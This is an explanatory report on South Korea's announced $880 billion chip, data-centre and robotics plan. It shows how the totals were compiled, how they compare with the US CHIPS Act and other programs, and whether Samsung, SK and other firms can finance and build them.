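# South Korea's $880 billion AI plan compared with programs in the United States, China, Japan, Taiwan and the Gulf

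## How to read a national AI investment figure

On 29 June 2026 the South Korean government announced three "mega projects" in semiconductors (chips), AI data centres and robotics. *Samsung, SK prep record spending to sustain South Korea's AI lead*, published by Bloomberg the same day (Lee and Choi, 2026), put the total at 1,350 trillion won or more, about $880 billion. The Next Web's *South Korea bets $880bn to win the AI era* (2026) gave the period as a decade. Both articles compare the plan with other governments' programs, including the US CHIPS Act of 2022, which provides $52.7 billion for chipmaking, research and training (Sargent, Sutter and Singh, *Frequently Asked Questions*, a 2023 guide for members of Congress). The Korean total is about seventeen times the CHIPS Act figure, but it also covers data centres and robotics, so the ratio does not show how much more South Korea is spending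 than the United States.

South Korea's $880 billion and the US CHIPS Act's $52.7 billion measure different things. The Korean figure is mostly what Samsung, SK, Naver and other companies say they will invest. The US figure is public money and excludes both chip companies' own investment and a tax credit created by the same law, initially worth 25% of the cost of a chip factory and now 35%. ITIF's *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025), from a Washington think tank, called the credit "even more important" than the law's grants and loans. The CHIPS Act also funds no AI data centres, which make up a large part of the Korean total.

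The two methods can give very different figures for the same project. Samsung expected to spend $37 billion on factories in Austin and Taylor, Texas, and the US Department of Commerce awarded it about $4.7 billion towards them, or 12.8% of the cost according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The project would add $37 billion to a total compiled by the Korean method, but only about $4.7 billion to a total of CHIPS Act awards.

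### What the money builds

Most of the money in programs like these goes into memory-chip factories, logic-chip factories, chip-packaging plants and data centres.

A chip factory, or fab, makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. It coats each wafer with a light-sensitive material, shines light through a patterned mask, and etches away part of the surface to leave a circuit. One wafer typically holds hundreds of chips. An advanced fab costs tens of billions of dollars, and the know-how to run one profitably is hard to copy.

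Logic chips perform computations and include the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Memory chips store data. DRAM holds the data a processor is using, and NAND keeps files when the power is off. As Sargent and colleagues explain, each type of chip generally needs its own kind of fab, so a country that is strong in memory cannot simply switch its factories to AI processors. Many designers of logic chips own no fabs. They hire a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, such as TSMC in Taiwan. Samsung makes both its own chips and chips for other firms.

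The fab sends the wafer to a packaging plant, which cuts it into chips, tests them and encloses them with electrical connections. Traditionally, each chip was packaged separately and then mounted on a circuit board. Advanced packaging joins several chips into one unit so that data moves between them faster. AI processors need it because their logic chips sit right beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM that supply them with data. Making an AI processor therefore requires a logic fab, a memory fab and an advanced packaging plant, often in different countries, and a shortage at any one of them holds up the other two.

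Server makers then mount the processors in racks. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes a current Nvidia rack that holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, takes up less than a square metre of floor and costs about $3 million. A data centre is a building full of such racks, with their power supply and cooling. Its size is usually given in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power.

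Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, find nearly the same split by costing a single rack. The rack accounts for 67% of the cost, electrical systems 12%, cooling 8%, the building 5% and land 3%. (They assume that the owner buys its electricity, so a dedicated power plant would be extra.) A developer that promises "a one-gigawatt data centre" may therefore mean $14 billion for a powered and cooled building where tenants install their own servers, or $44 billion with the computing hardware included.

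Data-centre owners pay for servers, and part of that payment reaches the chipmakers, who use it to build more fabs. The price of a server therefore already covers some of the cost of the fabs behind it. A total that adds fabs to the data centres they supply fairly records what companies spend, but it counts some of the same costs twice. Some of the money also leaves the country. Carpinelli and colleagues found that the AI spending boom of 2025 added less to US output than the headline sums implied, because so much of the hardware was imported. A country that builds data centres but makes no chips could expect most of its hardware spending to go abroad.

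### The kinds of money

Company investment is money a firm spends from its profits, borrowing or the sale of new shares. Samsung's own contribution to the Texas project is an example. The other kinds are public money, and they differ mainly in how much the state can hope to get back.

The state gets back nothing directly from a grant, such as Samsung's $4.7 billion. A tax credit lets a company subtract a share of its spending from its tax bill. Under a 25% credit, a chipmaker that installs $400 million of machines pays $100 million less tax. The state loses as much as it would on a $100 million grant, but the loss is missing revenue, which is probably one reason press totals so often omit it.

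A state loan, such as the $1.3 billion the US Department of Commerce agreed to lend the mining and magnet company USA Rare Earth, is repaid with interest unless the borrower fails. It therefore costs the state much less than the amount lent. If a government lends $1 billion at two percentage points below the market rate, it gives up about $20 million a year and takes on the risk of default. Adding that loan to a $1 billion grant and counting the total as $2 billion of support greatly overstates the help. With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay a company's bank if the company cannot, and it pays nothing unless that happens.

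State equity means the government receives shares in return for its money. In the same deal, USA Rare Earth gave the government shares valued at $277 million for $277 million of direct funding, so the state may make a profit or a loss.

A sovereign wealth fund also buys shares, but it is a state-owned fund that invests public savings, often from oil, usually for a financial return. If one pays $2 billion for a fifth of a foreign data-centre company, both countries can include that $2 billion in their totals. If the fund buys its shares from an earlier investor rather than the company, the money doesn't pay for anything new.

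The simplest kind is government purchase, in which the state buys the product. According to The Next Web, South Korea plans to buy humanoid robots for education, defence and disaster response, so that their makers have some early customers.

### Announced, committed and spent money

An announced sum is a stated intention. It is committed once a contract or law makes it binding, and spent once it is paid out. These three amounts can differ widely. The CHIPS Act is a useful example because its auditors publish the figures.

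US law separates authorising money from appropriating it. Physics Today's *CHIPS and Science Act heads to Biden's desk* pointed out that the act only authorised its budget targets for science agencies, and that Congress has no duty to fund such targets and often falls well short of them. An authorisation is therefore closer to an announcement than to a commitment. The act did appropriate the chip money, including $39 billion for factories, so that money was committed, though not yet to particular companies. The Department of Commerce then signed preliminary terms with applicants, but these don't guarantee an award. In June 2026, twelve companies with preliminary terms still had no final award on the public record.

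GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, found that by April 2026 Commerce had made final awards of $31.2 billion in direct funding and had paid out $13.1 billion. The delay is largely deliberate, because Commerce generally pays when a company reaches a milestone, such as finishing a building or reaching a minimum level of production. It can also demand money back if the company misses the final date for the whole project. A writer in the spring of 2026 could therefore have accurately given the size of the factory program as $39 billion, $31 billion or $13 billion.

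Governments can also cancel commitments. The act set aside a further $11 billion for research, but the Commerce Department later cancelled $7.8 billion in awards from that money. The largest was $7.4 billion for a nonprofit, which the department decided the previous administration had set up unlawfully.

The steps are less formal for a company. A chairman's pledge is an announcement. The company commits money when it signs contracts for construction, machines or electricity, and the spending later appears in its accounts as capital expenditure, its yearly spending on buildings, equipment and other lasting assets. The Next Web wrote that the Korean plan "commits" at least $880 billion, but in this stricter sense the sum was an announcement.

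### Five questions for any program

1. What does the total include? The Korean briefing produced at least four totals. AP's *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants* (2026) covered only the new chipmaking hub. Bloomberg's $880 billion added data centres. On the government's own website, Theresia (2026), in *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power*, gave 1,558 trillion won, or roughly $1 trillion. Yang (2026), in *South Korea unveils massive tech projects*, a China Daily story, reported nearly 5 quadrillion won, or $3.25 trillion.

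2. Over how many years? Spread evenly over a decade, $880 billion is $88 billion a year. The $39 billion for US factories covered five years, so $7.8 billion a year. Mixing totals with yearly figures causes real mistakes. Lee and Choi described the $880 billion as about 5% of South Korea's 2024 output, and The Next Web repeated it. South Korea produces a little under $2 trillion a year, so the whole sum is about half of one year's output, and 5% is right only for a single year's share. With data centres there is a further problem, because servers need replacing. The model in Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* puts the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt centre, running costs included, at $8.5 billion. That rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

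3. Who pays? Public and private money often sit in the same total, and a grant normally sits inside the cost of the project it supports. Adding Samsung's $4.7 billion award to its $37 billion project would count the award twice.

4. How much is binding? For public money the evidence is a budget law and signed awards, and for company money it is orders and construction contracts. Some scepticism about large pledges is reasonable, since companies can have reasons to make them that have little to do with factories. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that federal awards should ideally be 4% or less of a project's value. The Congressional Research Service found two companies, TSMC and Micron, whose awards had dropped below that share. In both cases the company had raised its planned investment, and neither had given up any of its award.

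5. What is it for? A government may want secure supplies for its armed forces, exports, computing power at home, or jobs outside the capital. Money labelled for chips need not be for AI. About 59% of the CHIPS Act awards made by January 2025 went to the most advanced logic chips and 20% to the most advanced memory, while 10% went to current and older types. More recent awards have paid for magnets and metal refining.

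### An invented example

Suppose a chipmaker announces a plan to spend $100 billion on two fabs over ten years, in a country with a 25% tax credit. As a first estimate, investment would average $10 billion a year, the state would forgo a total of $25 billion in tax, and the company would fund the remaining $75 billion.

The real cost is likely to be a little lower, and it arrives later. Under the US version of the credit, as PolicyRisk's *Title 26, Internal Revenue Code* summarises it, a company claims a percentage of the cost of equipment and buildings that it puts into service that year, and offices do not qualify. Say that land and offices take $10 billion of the plan. The credit then applies to $90 billion, which makes $22.5 billion. If the company spends evenly and the two fabs, equal in cost, open at the end of years five and ten, the running totals look like this:

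| Point in the plan | Company's spending before the credit | Credit claimed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the announcement | $0 | $0 |
| End of year 4 | $40 billion | $0 |
| End of year 5 | $50 billion | $11.25 billion |
| End of year 9 | $90 billion | $11.25 billion |
| End of year 10 | $100 billion | $22.5 billion |

In an economy that produces $1 trillion a year, the investment equals 1% of output each year, and the state's average yearly cost is under a quarter of 1%. For the same two fabs, a government will announce $100 billion if it publicises the company's plan and $22.5 billion if it publicises only its own support.

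Whether the state gets good value depends on how much the company would have invested without the credit, which neither figure shows. The state gives up $22.5 billion either way, but it gains $100 billion of investment if the company would have built nothing and only $20 billion if the company would have spent $80 billion anyway. Sargent and colleagues raised this as a question for Congress about the CHIPS Act. It is hard to answer for any program because nobody can observe what the company would have done without the help. The credit does limit the cost to the state if the chipmaker stops after the first fab. The state would then give up $11.25 billion, whereas it would already have paid out the whole of an advance grant for the full plan.

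## South Korea: what the plan contains and what the $880 billion counts

The $880 billion (1,350 trillion won) is the sum of two pledges. Samsung and SK Group's chipmaker, SK Hynix, plan to spend 800 trillion won on four memory fabs in the country's southwest. The conglomerates SK Group and GS Group and the internet company Naver plan to spend 550 trillion won on AI data centres. The business daily Edaily gave the same two components in *반도체·AI에 1350조 쏟는다…정부, 첨단산업 메가프로젝트 시동* (2026). The total excludes the packaging plants, chip research and robotics program that the government announced the same day.

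### Chips

Samsung and SK Hynix would each build two of the fabs in Honam, the southwestern region around Gwangju, for 400 trillion won per company. Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, named Gwangju as the leading candidate for its site, according to *Samsung, SK hynix pledge $519 bil. for southwestern chip hub* (Yi, 2026). SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, did not name a place. Neither company gave a completion date. Caixin Global reported that the president's chief of staff wants the fabs finished before the current presidential term ends in 2030.

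The four southwestern fabs would cost 800 trillion won, or 200 trillion (about $130 billion) each. Samsung's whole project in Texas costs less than a third as much as one of them, so "fab" evidently means something much larger here. SK Hynix plans to spend 600 trillion won on four fabs at Yongin, south of Seoul, or 150 trillion each, which suggests that the southwestern price is not far out of line for Korea. The cost per fab is probably high because each holds several production lines, which the company equips one after another over many years. Reuters reported that SK Hynix's 400 trillion won covers production equipment as well as the buildings, and that the company will proceed in stages, depending on demand and board approval. Comparisons of countries by the number of fabs they plan should account for this difference in size.

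The next largest chip item is 81 trillion won for packaging plants, mainly for HBM, in the central region of Chungcheong. Samsung accounts for 56 trillion of that, at Cheonan and Onyang, and the other 25 trillion presumably comes from SK Hynix. The government has also promised more than 30 trillion won over 15 years, or about 2 trillion won ($1.3 billion) a year, for next-generation memory and for "edge" AI chips, which run AI inside devices such as phones and cars.

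The southeast, around Busan and Gumi, would supply materials, parts and machines. Lee (2026), *대한민국 3대 메가프로젝트 브리핑*, a summary from Pusan National University's semiconductor institute, lists targets of 50% domestic supply for these goods and 100,000 chip workers.

Finally, the government promised to help both companies finish their existing sites near Seoul sooner, so that DRAM capacity doubles within five years. According to Caixin Global, Samsung will build the phases of its fifth plant at Pyeongtaek at the same time instead of one after another, saving three to four years. SK Hynix now plans to finish its last Yongin fab in 2033 rather than 2045, and Samsung plans to finish its Yongin park in 2040, seven years early. Reuters and a July brief by the accounting firm Samil PwC, *Q&A로 보는 ‘3대 메가프로젝트’* (2026), attribute the twelve-year gain to SK Hynix at Yongin, although The Next Web attributed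 it to the new southwestern fabs.

The southwestern fabs make up 59% of the $880 billion, but they probably won't produce much memory in the next five years. Most of the extra output in that period will have to come from sites near Seoul, and the $880 billion doesn't include the cost of those sites.

### Data centres

SK, GS and Naver plan to build 8.4 GW of data centres in a first phase. Samil PwC's overview puts 5 GW in the southeastern port of Ulsan (SK), 2.4 GW in Donghae on the east coast (GS) and 1 GW in the administrative city of Sejong (Naver). SK's share looks unsettled, because a map in the same overview shows 7 GW of SK data centres across five regions, with only 1 GW in Ulsan. South Korea's existing data centres have a total capacity of 2.57 GW.

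Sources disagree on when the data centres will be built. The Next Web and *South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions* (Bae, 2026) give 2029 as the completion date for all 8.4 GW. Reuters reported that the government wants construction to begin by the first half of 2028, and Samil PwC's map shows the centres opening in stages from 2029. The later dates seem more believable, since the companies would otherwise have to build more than three times the country's present capacity in under two years. The first buildings will probably open in 2029.

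In a second phase, SK would expand its own 5 GW to 15 GW by 2035, which brings the total to 18.4 GW.

The first phase costs 550 trillion won for 8.4 GW, or about 65 trillion won ($43 billion at the June exchange rate) per gigawatt. Epoch AI's typical figure per gigawatt is $44 billion with computing hardware and $14 billion without it, so the Korean sum almost certainly includes the servers and their AI processors. The two figures may be a little less close than they look, because Epoch AI counts gigawatts of server power. If the Korean 8.4 GW also has to run the cooling, the cost per gigawatt of server power is somewhat higher than $43 billion.

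If hardware takes the same share as in Epoch AI's estimate, a little over two-thirds, about 375 trillion of the 550 trillion won will go to computing equipment. That makes the choice of chip supplier one of the largest decisions in the plan. If the equipment uses Nvidia processors, much of the money would leave the country, although part would come back to Samsung and SK Hynix for the memory inside them.

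The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the second phase would bring the total to more than 1,000 trillion won by about 2035. SK alone expects to spend about 1,000 trillion won on its 15 GW, or 67 trillion per gigawatt. Adding GS's and Naver's share of the first phase, at the average price, gives about 1,220 trillion won for all 18.4 GW, which is consistent with the minister's figure and more than double the data-centre sum in the $880 billion. A total of exactly 1,000 trillion would leave 450 trillion for the second phase's 10 GW. That is 45 trillion per gigawatt, nearly a third less than in the first phase, and SK's figures suggest the second phase will cost more.

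### Physical AI

The third project is physical AI, the government's term for AI that acts in the world through robots, vehicles and factory machines. The government wants South Korea to be one of the top three countries in AI robots by 2030, and first in physical AI overall. It also wants Korean firms to raise their share of the world market for humanoid robots from about 1% in 2025 to 20%, though The Next Web gives the timeframe only as "over time".

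The growing market makes the 20% target harder to reach. If the world bought ten times as many humanoids as in 2025, Korean firms would have to sell 200 times as many as they did that year to reach 20% of the market. The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, acknowledged that China already mass-produces humanoids.

The announced steps cover most of what a robot maker needs:

- Factories. Hyundai Motor would build a "robot foundry" and a parts cluster at Saemangeum, an area of reclaimed land on the west coast. By analogy with chips, a robot foundry is presumably a plant that also builds robots for other firms. Samsung plans a production line for humanoids in Gumi.
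- Parts. The government wants domestic firms to make robot hands, sensors and actuators, the motors that move a robot's joints.
- Data and software. "Data factories" would collect training data from ten industries, and a Korean foundation model for robots would follow within about three years. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that developers adapt to particular tasks.)
- Customers. Factories would receive more than 1,000 industry-specific robots a year. Humanoids designed for ten major industries would go on sale in 2028, and the state would buy others for its own use.
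- People. The country would train 10,000 specialists in AI robotics over five years.

According to Samil PwC's brief, the government wants South Korea to become as good at building robots as it is at using them. The country has one of the world's highest densities of industrial robots, but it is weaker at designing robots and making their key parts.

The robotics project has no investment figure in Samil PwC's list of the government's figures, and the 800 and 550 trillion won already account for the whole $880 billion. Articles that describe $880 billion "for chips, data centres and robots" are therefore wrong to include robots. Robots will still get some public money, because the government's 2027 budget proposal has 21.3 trillion won for the three projects together (Jun, 2026, *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget*).

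### How the published totals fit together

The table lists the main totals being cited, from smallest to largest. The third column converts each won figure at 1,534 won to the dollar, the rate used to calculate the $880 billion, so the rows are comparable.

| Total in won | Dollar figure as published | At 1,534 won to the dollar | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 trillion | $518 billion to $585 billion | $522 billion | The four southwestern fabs |
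| Probably 881 trillion | More than $576 billion | $574 billion | Probably the fabs and the packaging plants |
| 1,350 trillion | $880 billion | $880 billion | The fabs and the first phase of data centres |
| 1,461 trillion | none | $952 billion | The same, plus packaging and chip research |
| 1,500 trillion | $971 billion | $978 billion | Investment outside greater Seoul, in round numbers |
| 1,558 trillion | about $1 trillion | $1.02 trillion | The total on the government's website, without a breakdown |
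| 1,600 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $1.04 trillion | The government's figure in November |
| About 2,500 trillion | none | $1.63 trillion | Probably all of SK's plans plus Samsung's Gwangju fabs |
| 4,755 trillion, or "nearly 5 quadrillion" | $3.25 trillion | $3.10 trillion | All domestic plans of Samsung and SK, some running to 2040 |

The dollar figures for chips differ mainly because sources used different exchange rates. AP converted the 800 trillion won into $518 billion, while The Korea Times (2026) gave $585 billion. The higher figure implies a rate of about 1,370 won to the dollar, far from the market rate in June. Yi's article in the same newspaper on the same day gave $519 billion.

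The $576 billion figure comes from a Reuters story, also published as the South China Morning Post's *South Korea unveils US$576 billion megaprojects to dominate AI, chip market* (2026), which presents it as the value of the megaprojects. At the story's exchange rate, it equals about 890 trillion won. The closest match among the official items is the fabs plus packaging, at 881 trillion won. If the figure came from those items, it excludes the data centres.

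The official total of 1,558 trillion won is harder to explain. *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* describes it as the cost of transforming three provincial regions, but itemises only the 800 trillion and the 550 trillion. Samil PwC also counted the packaging plants and the research money and reached 1,461 trillion, which leaves 97 trillion unexplained. One guess, based on its size, is that the remainder is SK Hynix's plan to spend 100 trillion won on NAND production at Cheongju, in the Chungcheong region. It could also include robots, power lines or water supply. If the official total includes all of Samil PwC's items, at most 97 trillion won, or 6% of the total, can be for robots.

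By November the government was using a figure of 1,600 trillion won. Wang (2026), in *South Korea aims to speed up chip fab openings by two years*, described this as planned private investment. The figure may be the 1,558 trillion won rounded up.

The largest totals count all the long-term investment Samsung and SK plan in South Korea, whether or not it belongs to the three projects. Samil PwC counted 2,655 trillion won for Samsung and 2,100 trillion for SK, or 4,755 trillion together. Yang put the overall plan at nearly 5 quadrillion won, or $3.25 trillion, which is the dollar value of a full 5 quadrillion. If that figure is based on the two groups' plans, rounding added about $150 billion.

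These plans overlap with the $880 billion, so the two figures should not be added together. Samsung's and SK's plans include the 800 trillion won for the southwestern fabs and about 330 trillion won for SK's share of the first data centres, estimated at the average price per gigawatt. Nearly a quarter of the 4,755 trillion won is therefore also counted in the $880 billion. Samil PwC also warns that both companies' totals include some previously planned investment.

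The time periods differ too. In Samsung's *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026), a disclosure to investors, Samsung Electronics gave a figure of 2,450 trillion won for 2026 to 2040. About 2,100 trillion of that is for chips, including 1,650 trillion for Yongin and existing sites and 400 trillion for Gwangju. The larger figure of 2,655 trillion also includes batteries and other businesses of the wider Samsung group. Samsung gave no date for a board decision and warned that the plan could change with market conditions, so in the terms used earlier the money is announced but not committed.

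Reports from before the briefing add to the confusion. On 28 June, Kang and Kim (2026), in *Samsung, SK reportedly to invest $1.3 trillion over 10 years*, cited a Korean newspaper's report that Samsung and SK would pledge up to 2,000 trillion won and that each would build four or five fabs around Gwangju. The two groups later pledged more than twice that amount, but at most half as many fabs.

### What SK pledged

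Reports of SK's pledge conflict. Yi wrote that SK would invest 1,100 trillion won in total, including memory fabs and data centres. Reuters, Yang and The Next Web reported 1,100 trillion won for chips and another 1,000 trillion for data centres, for a total of 2,100 trillion.

The higher figure is almost certainly right. Samil PwC's brief splits the chip money into 600 trillion won for Yongin, 100 trillion for Cheongju and 400 trillion for the southwest. These add up to exactly 1,100 trillion, so that amount does not include data centres. Park (2026), in *AI·반도체에 2500조… ‘대한민국 대도약’ 시동*, gave about 2,500 trillion won for the government's projects, including about 1,100 trillion for chips and about 1,000 trillion for data centres. That total is probably SK's figures for chips and data centres plus Samsung's 400 trillion for Gwangju, which add up to 2,500 trillion.

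It is less clear when SK would spend the money. Chey said that SK expects to invest an average of more than 100 trillion won a year in South Korea over the next ten years. At 100 trillion a year, spending the pledged 2,100 trillion would take 21 years. To spend it all by 2035, as The Next Web reports, SK would need to average about twice that rate. Either "more than 100 trillion" is a very cautious figure, or SK would spend a large part of the pledge after the mid-2030s. The second seems more likely to me because the plan depends on market demand at every stage.

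### The won and the dollar

Valuing 1,350 trillion won at $880 billion implies an exchange rate of about 1,534 won to the dollar. The won had strengthened to about 1,327 by early December, which made the same 1,350 trillion won worth about $1.02 trillion. The $137 billion increase is due entirely to the exchange rate.

The dollar figure for South Korea's plan rose by more than a third, from $880 billion in June to $1.2 trillion in November. About half of that increase came from a stronger won. The other half came from a 19% rise in the won figure, from 1,350 trillion to 1,600 trillion, probably because the November figure counts more of what the government had already announced in June.

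The figure $1.02 trillion can also mislead, because it equals both the 1,350 trillion won at the December exchange rate and the official 1,558 trillion won at the June rate. Two articles could use the same dollar figure for sums that differ by 208 trillion won.

The change in the exchange rate has some real effect, because the companies will buy many of their chipmaking machines and AI processors abroad, and a stronger won lets them buy more with the same budget. It makes little difference to what they pay Korean builders. But it is easy to read too much into the change. Converted at the December rate, the Korean data centres cost $49 billion per gigawatt instead of $43 billion, although the buildings are the same.

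### What the government wants

The most immediate aim is to keep South Korea's lead in memory chips. Samsung and SK Hynix make about two-thirds of the world's supply, and AI data centres have pushed demand well above what they can produce. The president's chief of staff argued that the country must add capacity ahead of demand or lose customers to rivals such as the American company Micron. The money fits this aim best, because all four southwestern fabs would make memory, as would most of the capacity near Seoul.

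A second aim is to spread industry beyond the capital region. The southwest has few large industrial centres and has long been poorer than the rest of the country. It is also the political base of President Lee Jae Myung's party, as AP noted. The industry minister also said that the area around Seoul is running short of power and water for new fabs. The government plans to give each region a speciality and to build company towns, with homes and schools, to attract workers.

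The plan would create a second chipmaking centre in the southwest, but on the companies' own figures the capital region would still get most of the chip money. Samil PwC's brief lists 2,030 trillion won of spending by Samsung at Pyeongtaek and Yongin and 600 trillion by SK Hynix at Yongin. The total near Seoul is therefore 2,630 trillion won, against 800 trillion in the southwest. This ratio of more than three to one is rough, because some of the total near Seoul is older investment and the periods may not match. Still, the $880 billion figure gives a misleading picture of the regional balance, because it includes the new fabs in the southwest and leaves out the larger sums near Seoul.

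The government also wants the new data centres to give priority to Korean AI chips and software. The chips are mostly neural processing units (NPUs), processors designed for the arithmetic of AI models. The government hopes they will be used for inference, which means running finished models rather than training new ones. Later it would like to export whole data-centre packages, with Korean chips, cooling, power equipment and software.

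The money fits this aim less well, because the 800 trillion won is for memory fabs and does little directly for Korean NPUs. The research program could help, but it has only 30 trillion won over 15 years and must also pay for work on memory. NPU designers would mainly gain customers from the plan, if SK, GS and Naver choose their chips over Nvidia's. Choi (2026) reported in *김정관 산업부 장관 “3대 메가프로젝트로 저성장 끊어내고 AI 강국으로 도약”* that experts at a public forum on the three projects on 2 November thought the plan leaned too heavily towards building fabs and data centres. They wanted more attention to non-memory chips, manufacturing data and the actual use of AI.

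## South Korea: who pays and whether it can be built on time

Samsung and SK Hynix could pay for the four southwestern fabs with about a year's profit at the current rate. The timetable is a bigger problem, because the government wants the first fab to produce memory chips by June 2030 on land that is still a working air base.

### Can the chipmakers afford it?

SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026 (Nam 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*), and Samsung's chip division made 106.5 trillion (Kwon 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*). If their combined profit stayed at about 190 trillion won a quarter, the two companies would earn 800 trillion won before tax in about thirteen months.

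Samsung and SK Hynix also have a lot of cash. The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to become 1st local firm with cash assets* (2026) put Samsung's cash at 214.8 trillion won at the end of September, nearly double the figure a year earlier. *Samsung, SK Hynix Cash Hits $223B* (Lee Gwang-young, 2026) put the two companies' combined cash at more than 329 trillion won, or about 41% of the cost of the four fabs.

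Shareholders will receive a large part of this money. SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to them for 2026, and Samsung says 90 to 110 trillion will be available, according to Prokerala's *Samsung to become 1st South Korean firm with $146.6 billion cash assets* (2026). Together, these amounts for a single year equal about a quarter of the cost of the southwestern fabs.

The companies also have other building plans. Samsung's capital expenditure for 2026 is 84.4 trillion won, including 76.8 trillion for chips. Its long-term plan includes about 2,100 trillion won for chips between 2026 and 2040, an average of 140 trillion a year, which is nearly twice the 2026 amount. Samsung can afford that at present, because it is a third of what its chip division would earn in a year at the third-quarter rate.

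The day after the announcement, the rating agency S&P took a similar view, judging that Samsung and SK hynix could pay for faster construction at Yongin (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026, *Accelerated Yongin investment well within Samsung, SK hynix financial flexibility*). That judgement concerned Yongin and does not settle whether the companies can also afford the southwest.

Paying for the plan depends on profits staying high. SK Hynix's operating profit was only about 11.4 trillion won in the third quarter of 2025, before rising 632% over the following year. If profit fell back to its 2025 level, the company would need almost nine years to earn the 400 trillion won it has pledged for its two southwestern fabs.

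Both companies are also building in the United States, but on a much smaller scale. Samsung has started up the clean room of its first fab in Taylor, Texas, and is moving in machines. SK Hynix is building a $3.87 billion packaging plant in Indiana. The Indiana plant and Samsung's $37 billion Texas project together come to about 54 trillion won at the December exchange rate, or 7% of the southwestern total. The $350 billion that Seoul pledged to Washington in a trade deal is separate. The American plants probably compete with the Korean ones more for experienced engineers than for cash. This could change, since Samsung told investors in October that it was considering more foundry capacity, including new fabs, and did not say where.

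### Will the memory boom last?

Memory chips from different makers are close substitutes, so their price depends heavily on how many chips the whole industry produces. In a shortage, prices rise and every maker orders new fabs. These take years to build and often open at about the same time, and then prices fall sharply. A company that commits its money when prices peak may not have its new fab ready until they are at their lowest.

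SK Hynix kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit. If its costs and output stayed the same, a 40% fall in prices would halve that profit and an 80% fall would eliminate it. Jim Handy, a memory-chip analyst, has warned that prices could return to their 2024 level. That would be a very large drop. SK Hynix's revenue more than quadrupled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and most of the increase must have come from higher prices because its output can't have grown nearly that fast.

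Long-term supply contracts give the companies some protection. SK Hynix has signed them with 14 large cloud providers, and they cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. That falls well short of the claim that it is effectively sold out to 2029. Samsung has contracts with ten large customers and is negotiating with ten more. It has already sold all its 2027 HBM output, and it aims to put 60% to 70% of its 2030 capacity under long-term contract.

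The contracts' value in a glut depends on their terms. A contract that fixes the quantity but lets the price follow the market would protect SK Hynix's sales volume but not its profit. A customer with too much memory in stock would also have good reason to renegotiate. And the southwestern fabs would start production too late to supply SK Hynix's contracts for 2027 and 2028.

SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, and Samsung, citing market research firms, expects supply to remain tight in 2028. Both companies benefit from forecasting a shortage because they are negotiating contracts as sellers. Many investors were less confident this summer. Zhang, in *三星、SK海力士现金储备超美股七巨头，股东要求分享AI红利*, reported that the two companies' shares had fallen 48% and 37% from their peaks. Some investors thought the companies were holding back cash because they doubted the profits would last. Both have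 since promised much larger payouts, which partly answers that complaint but leaves them with less cash for a downturn. Growing output from Chinese memory makers makes a downturn more likely.

A glut would probably delay or shrink the southwestern fabs rather than bankrupt their owners. A chipmaker can put up a building and wait to install most of the machines, and SK Hynix has said its spending will follow demand. This flexibility is sensible for the companies, but it makes the 800 trillion won investment dependent on a strong memory market well into the 2030s.

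### Who would pay for the data centres?

SK, GS and Naver have a harder financing problem. At the plan's average price per gigawatt, SK's share of the 550 trillion won is about 330 trillion, GS's about 157 trillion and Naver's about 65 trillion. Naver's one gigawatt would cost more than thirty times its 2024 operating profit of about 2 trillion won. SK Group can't simply spend the cash of its affiliate SK Hynix on data centres, because SK Hynix is a listed company with its own shareholders.

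The three companies will almost certainly have to borrow. Developers commonly set up a separate company for each data centre, put in part of the money and borrow the rest against the rent tenants have agreed to pay. If lenders covered 70% of the 550 trillion won, the owners would still have to put in 165 trillion won.

The owners would need much less money if the tenants brought their own servers. In Epoch AI's cost breakdown, the buildings, including power and cooling, account for about 175 trillion of the 550 trillion won. With the same 70% loan, the owners would have to raise about 53 trillion. The tenants would pay for the computing equipment, so the total investment in the country would be the same.

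Lenders will want to see signed leases. In 2025 SK agreed to build a data centre of about 0.1 gigawatts (GW) at Ulsan with a large customer, Amazon's cloud business, but that is roughly 1% of the 8.4 GW in the first phase. It is unclear who would rent most of the rest. Judged on financing alone, the data-centre pledge is weaker than the chip pledge.

### What the state contributes

The 21.3 trillion won proposed for the three projects in 2027 is nearly double the 2026 figure, which was about 10.8 trillion won based on the increase Jun reported. The government wants to create a special account for semiconductors, spend 2.6 trillion won on physical AI demonstrations and supply 10,000 GPUs for a national AI model. It would also help pay for power, water and industrial sites.

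Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. Korea Pro's *South Korea's 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026) put total spending at 825 trillion won, 4.1 trillion more than the government had requested. The three projects probably kept most of their money, since parliament increased the total. But lawmakers can move funds between items, so the final amount may differ from the proposed 21.3 trillion won, which would be 2.6% of the budget.

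Other public support comes in several forms:

- Research money. The 30 trillion won for new types of chip is spread over 15 years.
- Loans and equity. The National Growth Fund, which the government launched in December 2025, is to provide 150 trillion won over five years. Half comes from state-guaranteed bonds and half from private financial institutions. It serves many advanced industries, so only part of it will go to the three projects, and much of that will be money the state expects to get back.
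- Tax credits. Since 2025, large companies have been able to deduct 20% of their spending on qualifying chip equipment from their tax. If three-quarters of the 800 trillion won qualified, the credit would be worth 120 trillion.

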